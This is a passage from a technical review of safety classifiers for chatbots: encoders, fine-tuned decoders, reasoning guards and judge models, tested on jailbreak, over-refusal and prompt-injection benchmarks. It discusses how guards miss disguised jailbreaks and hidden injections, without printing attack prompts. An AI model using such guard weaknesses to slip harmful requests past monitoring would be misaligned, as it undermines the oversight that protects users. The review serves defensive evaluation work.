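| Untrained 8B, verdict and reason | 77.1 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 2.0 | 93.1 |

The encoder's advantage grows on unfamiliar text. With a classification head and full fine-tuning, it leads the decoder by about 4 points on Aegis 2.0, 5 on ToxicChat and 13 on WildJailbreak, where the decoder does little better than guessing. It also flags about half as many harmless OR-Bench prompts while catching more of the toxic ones. Both models read the first 256 tokens of each prompt, so truncation does not explain the difference. The encoder also needed less data. After 4,000 training prompts it led by 7 points on Aegis 2.0, and the decoder had closed about half of that gap by the end of training.

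Alderete and colleagues found LoRA and full fine-tuning equivalent on the encoder once they had tuned both learning rates, but they report this only for Aegis 2.0. The models in the table use the untuned rates, and LoRA's was four times the rate that later did best on the validation set. At these rates, LoRA trails full fine-tuning on the encoder by 2 points on Aegis 2.0 and by almost 6 on WildJailbreak. A poorly chosen learning rate may therefore reduce performance more on unfamiliar text than on the familiar test set. It is unknown whether a well-tuned LoRA encoder would match full fine-tuning on WildJailbreak.

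Changing only the style of the text had a similar effect. Alderete and colleagues put the Aegis 2.0 test prompts into capitals, which changes the tokens but not the request or its correct label. The fully fine-tuned encoder fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, and the decoder with a head fell from 80.8% to 57.6%. The decoders trained to write reasons lost about 8 points.

### What a reason after the verdict adds

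Training the decoder to write a reason after its verdict helped it far more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. With LoRA, the gain was 4 points on Aegis 2.0, 8 on ToxicChat and 13 on WildJailbreak. These gains brought the decoder level with the fully fine-tuned encoder on WildJailbreak and put it slightly ahead on ToxicChat. The decoder also flagged fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts (29%, down from 66%) and caught more toxic prompts (88%, up from 82%).

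The control experiments, in which other text replaced the reason, give a puzzling picture of why. On Aegis 2.0, borrowed reasons kept part of the gain and a fixed sentence kept none. The share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged followed a similar pattern:

| Text after the verdict in training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 58.1 |
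| A reason from any other prompt | 44.3 |
| A reason from another prompt with the same label | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 29.1 |

More than half of the reduction remained even when the reasons had nothing to do with the prompts, so learning what makes each prompt harmful can't be the whole explanation. Alderete and colleagues point out that the decoder learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps. After that, the sentence added almost nothing to the loss, whereas the varied reasons kept adding to it throughout training. They suggest that LoRA may depend on this continuing signal more than full fine-tuning does, but they have not tested this.

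The reasons also complicate the comparison between the encoder and the decoder. Ministral, the model that does best on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, wrote them, and the decoder may have learned from them some of Ministral's ability to tell requests that only sound alarming from harmful ones. The encoder was trained only on the labels because it does not write text.

### The larger model without training

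On prompts like those in the training data, every trained model scored higher than Ministral did when it answered with one word. The fully fine-tuned encoder had the clearest lead, 7.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 12.1. The decoder with a LoRA-trained head led by only 1.2 points, which could easily be noise. Some of the trained models' advantage presumably comes from learning what the Aegis 2.0 annotators counted as a violation, since Ministral had only a one-sentence description of the task.

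On WildJailbreak, Ministral's one-word verdict beat every trained model by 8 to 23 points. The trained models also flagged between 27% and 66% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for Ministral. Those rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because OR-Bench includes only prompts that look harmful. Still, a company whose users often ask about medicines, crime fiction or computer security would have good reason to worry about false positives.

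A different threshold would not remove Ministral's lead. The next table gives ROC-AUC for Ministral and the models with a classification head. Alderete and colleagues scored Ministral by comparing its probabilities for the two verdict words.

| Test set | Ministral 8B | Encoder, full | Encoder, LoRA | Decoder, full | Decoder, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.862 | 0.927 | 0.915 | 0.896 | 0.871 |
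| WildJailbreak | 0.903 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.597 | 0.560 |
| ToxicChat | 0.951 | 0.925 | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| OR-Bench, harmless and toxic | 0.994 | 0.918 | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.653 |

Alderete and colleagues also set the encoder's threshold to catch the same share of harmful prompts as Ministral. At that threshold, the fully fine-tuned encoder flagged 20% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and 30% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while Ministral flagged 5% and 3%.

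But the best encoder looks better on ROC-AUC than its over-flagging alone would suggest. It ranks ToxicChat and OR-Bench prompts almost as well as prompts like those it was trained on, and does much worse only on WildJailbreak. It trails Ministral by a wide margin on OR-Bench mainly because Ministral does far better there than on Aegis 2.0. The decoders with a classification head have a more serious problem, because their ranking collapses on OR-Bench as well as on WildJailbreak.

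Factors other than its lack of specialised training could favour Ministral. It is much larger and belongs to another model family, and its pretraining data may have included the test sets. Language models generated WildJailbreak and OR-Bench, and filtered OR-Bench, so another language model may reproduce their labels more easily. The gap is smallest on ToxicChat, which is the only one of the three sets that comes from real users and the only one on which some trained models score higher than Ministral.

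Truncation affects some of the comparisons. Decoders that generate a verdict read only the first 128 tokens of each prompt, while Ministral read 211. In WildJailbreak, 81% of the harmful prompts rewritten as jailbreaks are longer than 128 tokens and 19% are longer than 256. Truncation matters less when measuring the effect of adding a reason, because the decoders with and without reasons read the same amount of text.

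Alderete and colleagues say the repeated unsafe prompts in the Aegis 2.0 training data may also have contributed to the over-flagging, but they did not test this by training a model without those prompts.

### A small encoder against a guard that reasons

LeanGuard, with 395 million weights, is the ModernBERT classifier that caught far more violations at a 1% false-positive rate than a guard that reasons before giving its verdict. To test whether the reasoning helps, its developers trained both kinds of guard on the same data.

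The data came from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which combined 127,544 labelled examples from four existing datasets. Given each example and its correct label, GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps leading to that label. A GuardReasoner model learns to write such steps before giving its verdict. It then gets extra training on hard examples, which it classifies correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

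LeanGuard learned from the labels alone and averaged an F1 of 82.90. LeanGuard and GuardReasoner also differ in size, design and pretraining, so this average does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A better test used one decoder with 1.24 billion weights and removed only the reasoning from its training. It scored 81.42 without reasoning and 81.35 with it, a difference smaller than LeanGuard's variation between seeds. A decoder with 3 billion weights led to the same conclusion.

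LeanGuard's developers argue that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When they generated the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5% of texts. A simple classifier applied to the decoder's internal vectors was about as confident that a text was harmful near the start of the reasoning as at the end. This is good evidence about GuardReasoner's training method, but other methods might teach a model to reason more usefully. GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each explanation, so the guard had little chance to learn to correct a wrong initial verdict. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar method in which the model that writes the reasoning is also given the label, but it adds a filter to remove explanations that reveal the label or are too long.

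The LeanGuard result seems to conflict with the large benefit that Alderete and colleagues found from reasons, but the reason comes after the verdict in one experiment and before it in the other. Alderete and colleagues also found their largest gains on unfamiliar text, while most of LeanGuard's average comes from familiar sources.

### How much of LeanGuard's test is unfamiliar

LeanGuard's average covers 13 tests. Six of them use a dataset whose training portion is in LeanGuard's own training data.

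| Task | Same source as training | Other sources | Share of test texts from a training source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | ToxicChat, Aegis, WildGuardTest | OpenAI's moderation test set, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench | 71% |
| Harmful responses | BeaverTails, WildGuardTest | HarmBench, SafeRLHF, XSTest | 61% |
| Refusals | WildGuardTest | XSTest | 78% |

The published averages match a calculation that averages the tests within each task, weighted by number of texts, and then averages the three tasks equally. By that calculation, sources that also supplied training data account for about 70% of LeanGuard's headline score. SafeRLHF is partly connected to those sources, because the research group that released it also released BeaverTails. A third of the average measures whether a chatbot refused a request, which is not a policy violation.

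The ranking of two guards can reverse when one of them was trained on text from the same source as the test set. Liu and colleagues compared their smallest GuardReasoner, which uses the same training sources as LeanGuard, with the 8-billion-weight Llama Guard 3. GuardReasoner had the higher F1 on ToxicChat, one of its training sources (72.4 to 53.1), but the lower F1 on OpenAI's test set, which is not one of them (70.1 to 79.7). Different thresholds and definitions of harm probably also explain some of this reversal.

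The average of 82.90 is therefore mainly evidence about performance on familiar text. On HarmBench responses, an unfamiliar set, LeanGuard scored 81.6 and the 1.24-billion-weight GuardReasoner scored 84.5. With only 602 responses, the test is too small to show that GuardReasoner is better on unfamiliar text, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the overall result carries over.

When 30% of the training labels were randomly flipped, LeanGuard lost about 2.5 points of F1, while T5, a smaller model with both an encoder and a decoder, lost 4.6. This experiment has a similar limit because it included no reasoning guard trained on the same corrupted labels, so it does not show that encoders tolerate random labeling mistakes better than reasoning decoders do.

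The advantage in recall at a 1% false-positive rate matters more to a company, since few companies can tolerate blocking much permitted text. This advantage depends partly on how the reasoning guard is scored. LeanGuard's developers used the probability of the verdict word after the reasoning, which by then is close to 0 or 1. Another score, such as the share of several attempts that end in "harmful", might separate harmful from permitted text better.

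LeanGuard is also easy to retrain. It reached an average F1 of 81.4 with a quarter of the training data, and retraining it for a new policy would require only new labels. A reasoning guard would also need new explanations for every example.

### Encoders against judge models

Jeon, Medler and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) asked in *Do Encoders Suffice?* whether encoders could replace the judge models that companies use to test chatbots against attacks. The classifier sees the final question and the chatbot's response, and decides whether the response is harmful. Jeon and colleagues trained two encoders, with 150 million and 400 million weights, from the same family that Alderete and colleagues used.

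They sent 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets to 16 chat models, either directly or through attacks that spread or disguise the request, and collected 563,216 question-response pairs. Each time they split the data into training and validation sets, they kept all the responses to a question in the same set.

Seven judges voted on each response, and the majority verdict became its training label. The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 overall and 0.10 for attacks that split a request into harmless-looking parts. Jeon and colleagues also trained encoders on a filtered set of about 307,000 responses, keeping only those that every judge considered safe or at least five considered harmful. Kappa in that set was 0.81, but removing responses on which the judges disagreed was bound to raise it.

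The final test used 42,899 responses from four newer chat models. The prompts came from two published test sets that Jeon and colleagues had kept out of training. The first, *JailbreakBench* (2024), has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The second is the public sample of 1,200 prompts from *AILuminate* (2025), an industry benchmark. Some prompts may still overlap with the training data, because JailbreakBench took 45 of its harmful requests from earlier collections, some of which also supplied training prompts. This affects at most 45 of the 1,400 prompts, so it probably changed the scores very little.

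The table gives results for both encoders and four of the other systems. AILuminate and SorryBench each have a published method for judging responses, and Jeon and colleagues ran both with a general-purpose language model. The last column is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in their results.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share flagged | Implied share of violations |
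|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate's method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| SorryBench's method, GPT-4o mini | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Encoder, 150 million | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Encoder, 400 million | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Simple prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 | 25.1% | 4.8% |

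Both encoders have higher F1 scores than Llama Guard 4 and the simply prompted judge, but score far below the two best judges. The 150-million-weight encoder also has a higher F1 than the larger one, but this is misleading because the two rank the responses about equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.939 and 0.929. They differ mainly in where the threshold from the validation set happened to fall. The larger encoder flags about 10% of permitted responses and the smaller one about 2%. If half the responses were violations and those rates stayed the same, the larger encoder would have an F1 of 0.88 and the smaller one 0.72.

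The larger encoder did much better on attacks that split a request into parts, missing 12% of those violations compared with 51% for the smaller one. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these attacks to the encoders receiving only the last exchange, without the earlier turns. However, some of the larger encoder's improvement must come from flagging text more readily, since it also missed far fewer violations overall.

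### Labels that do not fit their description

The implied share of violations comes from a simple identity. The share flagged times precision is the share of all texts that are correctly flagged violations. Dividing by recall gives the share that are violations. For the larger encoder,

0.1344 × 0.304 / 0.854 = 0.048

Across the classifiers in the table, this gives between 4.3% and 4.8%, or close to one text in twenty. The differences are a little too large to come from rounding alone.

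That is very hard to reconcile with how Jeon and colleagues describe their labels. They write that each response inherited its original prompt's label and that nobody labelled the responses themselves. Half of the 200 JailbreakBench requests are harmful, and AILuminate's suppliers wrote their prompts to test whether a chatbot will give a hazardous response. If every AILuminate prompt counted as hazardous, about 1,300 of the 1,400 prompts (93%) would be labelled harmful. The larger encoder flags only 13.4% of responses, so its recall could then be no higher than about 14%, but Jeon and colleagues report 85%.

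The labels used for scoring must therefore have come from somewhere else, or the paper describes them incorrectly. A rate of about 5% would be plausible if the labels described the responses, because recent chat models refuse most harmful requests. Another possible source is the panel of judges. The test would then measure how well each system predicts a vote like the one the encoders learned from, and judges on the panel would be scored against labels they had helped to produce. The two highest-scoring judges in the table agreed with each other unusually often in the training data. That would fit labels based on votes, but also two judges that are simply better than the rest.

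Until this is resolved, the F1 scores are weak evidence about how well encoders find real violations. The same doubt applies to a second test by Jeon and colleagues, which kept only responses the judges largely agreed on. The encoders' F1 rose to between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on their size and training labels. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels had held the scores down more than the encoders' design had. But removing disputed responses also removes the difficult ones, so scores would probably have risen even if every original label had been correct.

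The measurements of speed and cost do not depend on the labels. On a machine with eight graphics processors, the smaller encoder took a median of 16 milliseconds to process one text and the larger one took 20. Llama Guard 4 took 917 milliseconds, a delay that users would notice. When the machine processed eight texts at a time, the smaller encoder handled 245 a second, the larger one 101 and Llama Guard 4 only 1.3. At the machine's rental price of $22.03 an hour, processing a million texts would cost about $25 with the smaller encoder, $60 with the larger one and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4.

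Better software would probably reduce that gap. Llama Guard 4 has 80 times as many weights as the smaller encoder but was 187 times slower, and processing texts in batches hardly sped it up. Both results suggest that it used the hardware inefficiently. But even an 80-fold gap would matter to a company that checks every message.

### Where the three studies agree

All three studies find that a small encoder can compete with fine-tuned decoders that are the same size or much larger. Alderete and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because their encoder and decoder differ in little besides architecture. The LeanGuard experiments support the finding mainly for text like the training data. Jeon and colleagues' results are consistent with it, but their labels are too uncertain to add much.

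None of the studies shows a small encoder matching a good judge model across several unfamiliar sources. Alderete and colleagues' encoder came close to an 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning on real users' prompts, but did much worse than it on WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. Jeon and colleagues' encoders did worse than the two best judges, and LeanGuard was compared mainly with other fine-tuned guards.

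Jeon and colleagues recommend using an encoder as a first filter and a slower judge for the harder cases, which seems sensible given the difference in cost. With their larger encoder, the judge would process only about 13% of responses and could clear many of the false alarms. The 15% of violations that the encoder passed would never reach the judge, so a company should set the encoder's threshold low and regularly send the judge a random sample of the texts that the encoder lets through.

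## Why a good validation score may not carry over

The fully fine-tuned encoder that Alderete and colleagues tested scored 84.6% on prompts from Aegis 2.0, its training source, but 69.6% on WildJailbreak. A validation set from Aegis 2.0 could not have revealed this drop, because its prompts come from the same distribution as the training data. Such a drop can have several causes that need different remedies, and published results often fit more than one cause.

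### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose most violations in the bank's training data came from one adviser, who began every letter with "Further to our meeting". A classifier could learn that phrase instead of the rule. It would still do well on validation letters, which include some by the same adviser, but it would miss the same violations from a chatbot that doesn't use the phrase.

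Hate-speech researchers ran into this problem early. They often collected posts by searching for particular terms or accounts, so each dataset had its own typical words. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder, on five such datasets and tested it on tweets from the largest one. BERT reached an F1 of 68.8 after training on other tweets from that dataset. When trained on just one of the other four datasets, it scored 45.3 at best and 30.6 on average. When trained on all four together, it scored 50.7.

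The test tweets were the same each time, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the fall. Different definitions of hate speech could explain part of it. A misplaced threshold could also explain part of it, because training on the four other datasets lowered recall from 65.0% to 41.5% but precision only from 73.0% to 65.3%.

Some shortcuts are single words, such as names of minority groups, slurs, and swear words that target nobody. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) measures how much a classifier relies on such words by its false-positive rate on permitted posts that contain them.

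Guard models later showed a similar gap on ToxicChat. The smallest LoRA-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 on text like its training data to 0.40 or less on ToxicChat. Some of that drop is because violations are rarer in ToxicChat, where a random ranking would score only about 0.07.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a more direct test, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Some prompts were attacks on chatbots and the others were harmless. The classifiers were probes on the internal vectors of four language models. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset after training on the other 17, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.912. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

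The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless business emails from the company Enron when its training data included other emails from the same set, and 17.4% when it included none. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so the probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same vectors 89% of the time.

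To look for shortcuts, Fomin split the vectors into features that are easier to interpret. Write w for a feature's weight in a probe trained on everything and w₋ᵢ for its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is

r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w)

A feature with r near 1 does not depend on any single dataset. Fomin counted features with r below 0.5 as shortcuts and found 14 among the 50 features with the largest weights. Removing those 14 changed the ROC-AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including a critic like the one Markov and colleagues used, also failed to close the gap.

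Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The ROC-AUC of 0.912 was calculated by pooling scores from separately trained probes, each applied to a different held-out dataset. If the probes' scores are on different scales, the pooled ROC-AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold varied widely between the held-out datasets, so these differences probably account for part of the gap.

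### Feature distortion

Full fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares it with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only the final layer.

To see how the damage happens, suppose a pretrained network reduces each text to one number, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures formal recommendations and x₂ measures colloquial ones. It weights the two equally, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies the network's number by v, which starts at 0. The correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The training letters contain only formal recommendations, so x₂ is 0 in all of them.

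| | v | b₁ | b₂ | Score for a formal recommendation | Score for a colloquial one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | | | | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |

Both methods fit the training letters perfectly. Full fine-tuning does so by changing v and b₁ together, but it leaves b₂ unchanged because the slope of the loss with respect to b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is zero in the training letters. As a result, the network represents formal and colloquial recommendations differently, and the head suits only the formal ones. If v had started at 2, there would have been no error to correct and b₁ would not have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first and then all the weights.

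Across ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image collections, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar images and linear probing 83%. On unfamiliar images, full fine-tuning averaged 59% and linear probing 66%. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model improved on full fine-tuning alone by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Linear probing has the advantage only when the pretrained features are good and the new images are very different from the familiar ones. Full fine-tuning could do better when the features were weaker or the two collections were nearly alike.

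Later evidence is mixed. *Feature Protection For Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, raised accuracy on familiar images from 68.3% to 81.5% but lowered average accuracy on five unfamiliar variants from 58.3% to 53.8%. As fine-tuning went on, even a new head trained on unfamiliar images did worse, which suggests that the features had deteriorated. But the theory also predicts that features change more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports no significant difference in CLIP. In one set of images, features changed more for the unfamiliar ones.

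There is less evidence for text. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that training the head first reduced later changes to the features, which supports part of the theory for language models. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) includes toxic posts in its data, but it is about recognising unfamiliar text rather than labelling it correctly.

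LoRA freezes the original weights but still changes the vectors that reach the head, so protecting the features is not a good reason to choose it. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that, with very few training examples, full fine-tuning made only tiny changes to the weights and transferred better than methods such as LoRA. Alderete and colleagues' fully fine-tuned encoder also beat the LoRA version on every unfamiliar test set, although LoRA's learning rate was too high. Training the head first takes little compute and is worth trying, but its 10-point gain on images may not carry over to policy classifiers.

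### The validation trap

*PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to classify chat messages from the online game World of Tanks into six classes, from non-toxic to extremism. The competition used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes. Several systems did well on the validation set and much worse on the test set.

| System | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
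|---|---|---|
| A model first trained on chat from another game | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2B, in two stages | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B with 5% synthetic training data | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The system with 5% synthetic data came fourth of 35 teams, although four others had higher validation scores. Pulipaka calls this a "validation trap" and suggests that annotators labelled the test messages differently, which lowered the scores of models that rarely predicted the less common classes.

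That explanation is doubtful. The non-toxic class makes up 81.0% of the training messages and 80.9% of the test messages, and the other classes' shares match about as closely. A random split of one collection would produce this match, and the same labelling habits would then apply to both parts.

Chance could explain much of the pattern, because the test set has only eight threats and three extremist messages, and each of these classes counts for a sixth of the score. The winning version of Llama found all three extremist messages and wrongly labeled one other message extremist. Missing one of the three would have lowered its macro-F1 by 3 points, and missing all of them by 14, to 0.48. A few difficult messages could also lower most of the systems' scores at once. Even GPT-4o mini, which was not trained on this data and so could not overfit it, lost 5 points.

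The effect of synthetic data looks noisy too. As its share of the training data rose in steps from zero to 15%, Llama's test scores were 0.60, 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.46, 0.59 and 0.53. Pulipaka interprets this as a narrow optimum at 5%, but without repeated runs, the peak could easily be luck.

Developers who compare many settings on one validation set risk favouring those that suit its peculiarities, especially when a few rare messages decide the score. Adding more examples of the rare classes and training with several random seeds would reduce this risk, but neither would reveal a shortcut that works on both the training and validation sets.

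### Familiar benchmarks

A guard model may also do well on a public benchmark because its training data included the benchmark's prompts, a problem researchers call contamination. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on about 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests contamination as one explanation for Qwen3Guard's drop but says the test cannot prove it.

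Accuracy is a poor measure here because the two sets have very different shares of violations. The new set has 135 violations and 10 permitted prompts, so accuracy on it is almost the same as recall. About 500 of the public prompts are permitted, and a guard that rarely flags anything gets most of those right. Young's totals give a rough estimate of recall on each set, partly because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts and not the stated 1,445. The table gives ranges because it isn't known how many of the 10 permitted prompts in the new set each guard passed.

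| Guard | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Estimated recall, public (%) | Estimated recall, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of violations in both sets, so the different mix of prompts accounts for most or all of the fall. The mix does not explain the results for Qwen3Guard or WildGuard, which caught far fewer of the new violations.

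Contamination could explain the fall in scores, but the new prompts were also harder. Young wrote them to test the guards, and many present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, without any openly harmful wording. Some are questions that an employee could ask innocently, so a guard's own policy might permit them. A researcher could separate these explanations by writing new prompts in the same plain style as the public ones. A large fall in scores on those would point to contamination, while a fall only on disguised requests would point to difficulty.

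Granite Guardian caught only about half the violations in each set and flagged 26% of the permitted prompts, so its small drop in performance is not a good reason to choose it.

### A detector tested on another task

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger fall. A small detector based on DeBERTaV3 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts written by a language model and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not recognise new ones.

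A change of task is a better explanation for the zero. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says the detector finds prompt injections but not jailbreaks. Prompt injections are instructions inserted into a prompt to manipulate a language model. The 100 violations in the JailbreakBench set are requests for harmful content with no inserted instructions, so "no injection" is the correct answer under the detector's rule, though the benchmark counts it as a mistake. Fomin also found that the detector caught none of the harmful requests in another collection.

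The perfect score is also weak evidence of memorisation, because a detector that misclassified 5% of such prompts would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

Neves and colleagues say that each F1 on JailbreakBench is the best that any threshold can give, but this cannot be right for the score of zero. Half the prompts are violations, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a fixed threshold or a narrow range of them. Their own system, GuardNet, also looks less impressive next to 0.667, since it scored 0.714 with a threshold chosen on the same 200 prompts.

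Protect AI's detector may still generalise badly on the task it was built for. Protect AI reports 99.7% recall on 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, but Fomin found that the detector caught only 8% of injections hidden in material such as emails and documents. That warning is more relevant to a company that wants to detect injections. The same kind of mismatch is harder to notice when two policies differ only slightly, and a classifier can fit one company's policy too closely to be useful under another.

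### Text from a later period

Even if the source and policy stay the same, people start writing about new things in new ways. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) present a system that monitors text for such changes and then retrains a small encoder with LoRA. They trained it on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments labelled for toxicity, and tested it on comments from 2017. In a second experiment, they trained it on Jigsaw, another such collection, and tested it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech and permitted text that people wrote to fool classifiers.

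DriftGuard compares a batch of new texts with a reference batch from the training source. An alarm from any one monitor triggers retraining.

| Monitor | Needs labels or annotations for new texts? | Change on Civil Comments | Change on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of short character sequences | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Average uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219 (alarm) |
| Average violation score | No | −0.001 | +0.141 (alarm) |
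| Share of texts flagged | No | −0.001 | +0.165 (alarm) |
| Share of attacks on identity groups | Yes | +0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Missed violations as a share of all texts | Yes | +0.012 (alarm) | +0.131 (alarm) |

For the character sequences, DriftGuard uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two frequency distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For uncertainty, it uses the entropy of each score p:

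H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 when p is 0.9, so the average H rises when more texts have scores near 0.5.

Xin and colleagues conclude that several monitors can find changes that a general comparison of the texts misses. The table supports this, but every monitor that raised an alarm on Civil Comments needed labels or annotations for the new comments, so a company with only the texts and the classifier's scores would have received no alarm. The researchers suggest delayed reviews or weaker signals as substitutes, but they tested the system with complete labels. They report no test on batches without real change, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

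After an alarm, DriftGuard selects 800 recent labelled examples for retraining. The target mix is 35% violations with low scores, 25% attacks on identity groups that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% permitted texts with high scores and 15% texts with the highest entropy. The permitted texts are meant to stop the retrained classifier from flagging too much. Choosing the 800 requires labels for a larger pool, which for DynaHate had 3,000 examples, half of them reserved for setting the threshold.

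The next table compares this selection with no update and with 800 random examples split evenly between the classes. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall and the share of violations in each test set, which is about 50% for Civil Comments and 55% for DynaHate.

| Update | Civil Comments recall (%) | Civil Comments false-positive rate (%) | DynaHate recall (%) | DynaHate false-positive rate (%) |
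|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 21.5 | 71.1 | 63 |
| 800 random examples | 85.0 | 20.2 | 81.7 | 70 |
| 800 selected examples | 87.8 | 21.1 | 85.2 | 71 |

On Civil Comments, retraining on the selected examples raised recall by about 3 points without increasing false positives, a modest but useful gain. The DynaHate result is much less useful because most of the extra recall came with extra false positives. The retrained classifier flagged 71% of permitted texts, and its F1 for violations was about 0.70, no better than the 0.71 from flagging everything.

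Xin and colleagues also report that the classifier updated with random examples missed a smaller share of violations than the one updated with selected examples, despite its lower recall. These results cannot both be true on the same test set, so those figures for the random update are probably wrong.

Time alone seems to have reduced detection very little. The researchers aimed for a threshold that would catch 85% of violations in the source data, and the original classifier caught 84.5% of those in the 2017 comments. On DynaHate, the same procedure gave 71.1%. But Civil Comments covers only a few years, and the researchers sampled toxic and permitted comments in fixed numbers, which hides any change in prevalence. Detection could fall further over a longer gap or when a new topic suddenly appears.

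### When familiar and unfamiliar accuracy rise together

A validation score can still be useful for choosing between models. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. Accuracy was usually lower on the unfamiliar images, but models that did better on familiar images generally did better on unfamiliar ones too. On many pairs of datasets, the results lay almost exactly on a straight line once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For one pair, covering 1,060 models, the line explained 99.5% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

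The policy classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. The eight combinations of model, output and training method rank in the same order on Aegis 2.0 and WildJailbreak, apart from one tie. A developer who chose among them by their scores on familiar prompts would have made the right choice but greatly overestimated how well the chosen classifier would do on WildJailbreak.

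The untrained 8-billion-parameter model does not fit this pattern, since it scored lowest on Aegis 2.0 and highest on WildJailbreak. The pattern is most reliable for models that learned the task from the same data, and published guards usually learned it from different data. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard came first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones.

The pattern can also fail among models trained on the same data. Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for tumour detection. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Such differences can arise because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently.

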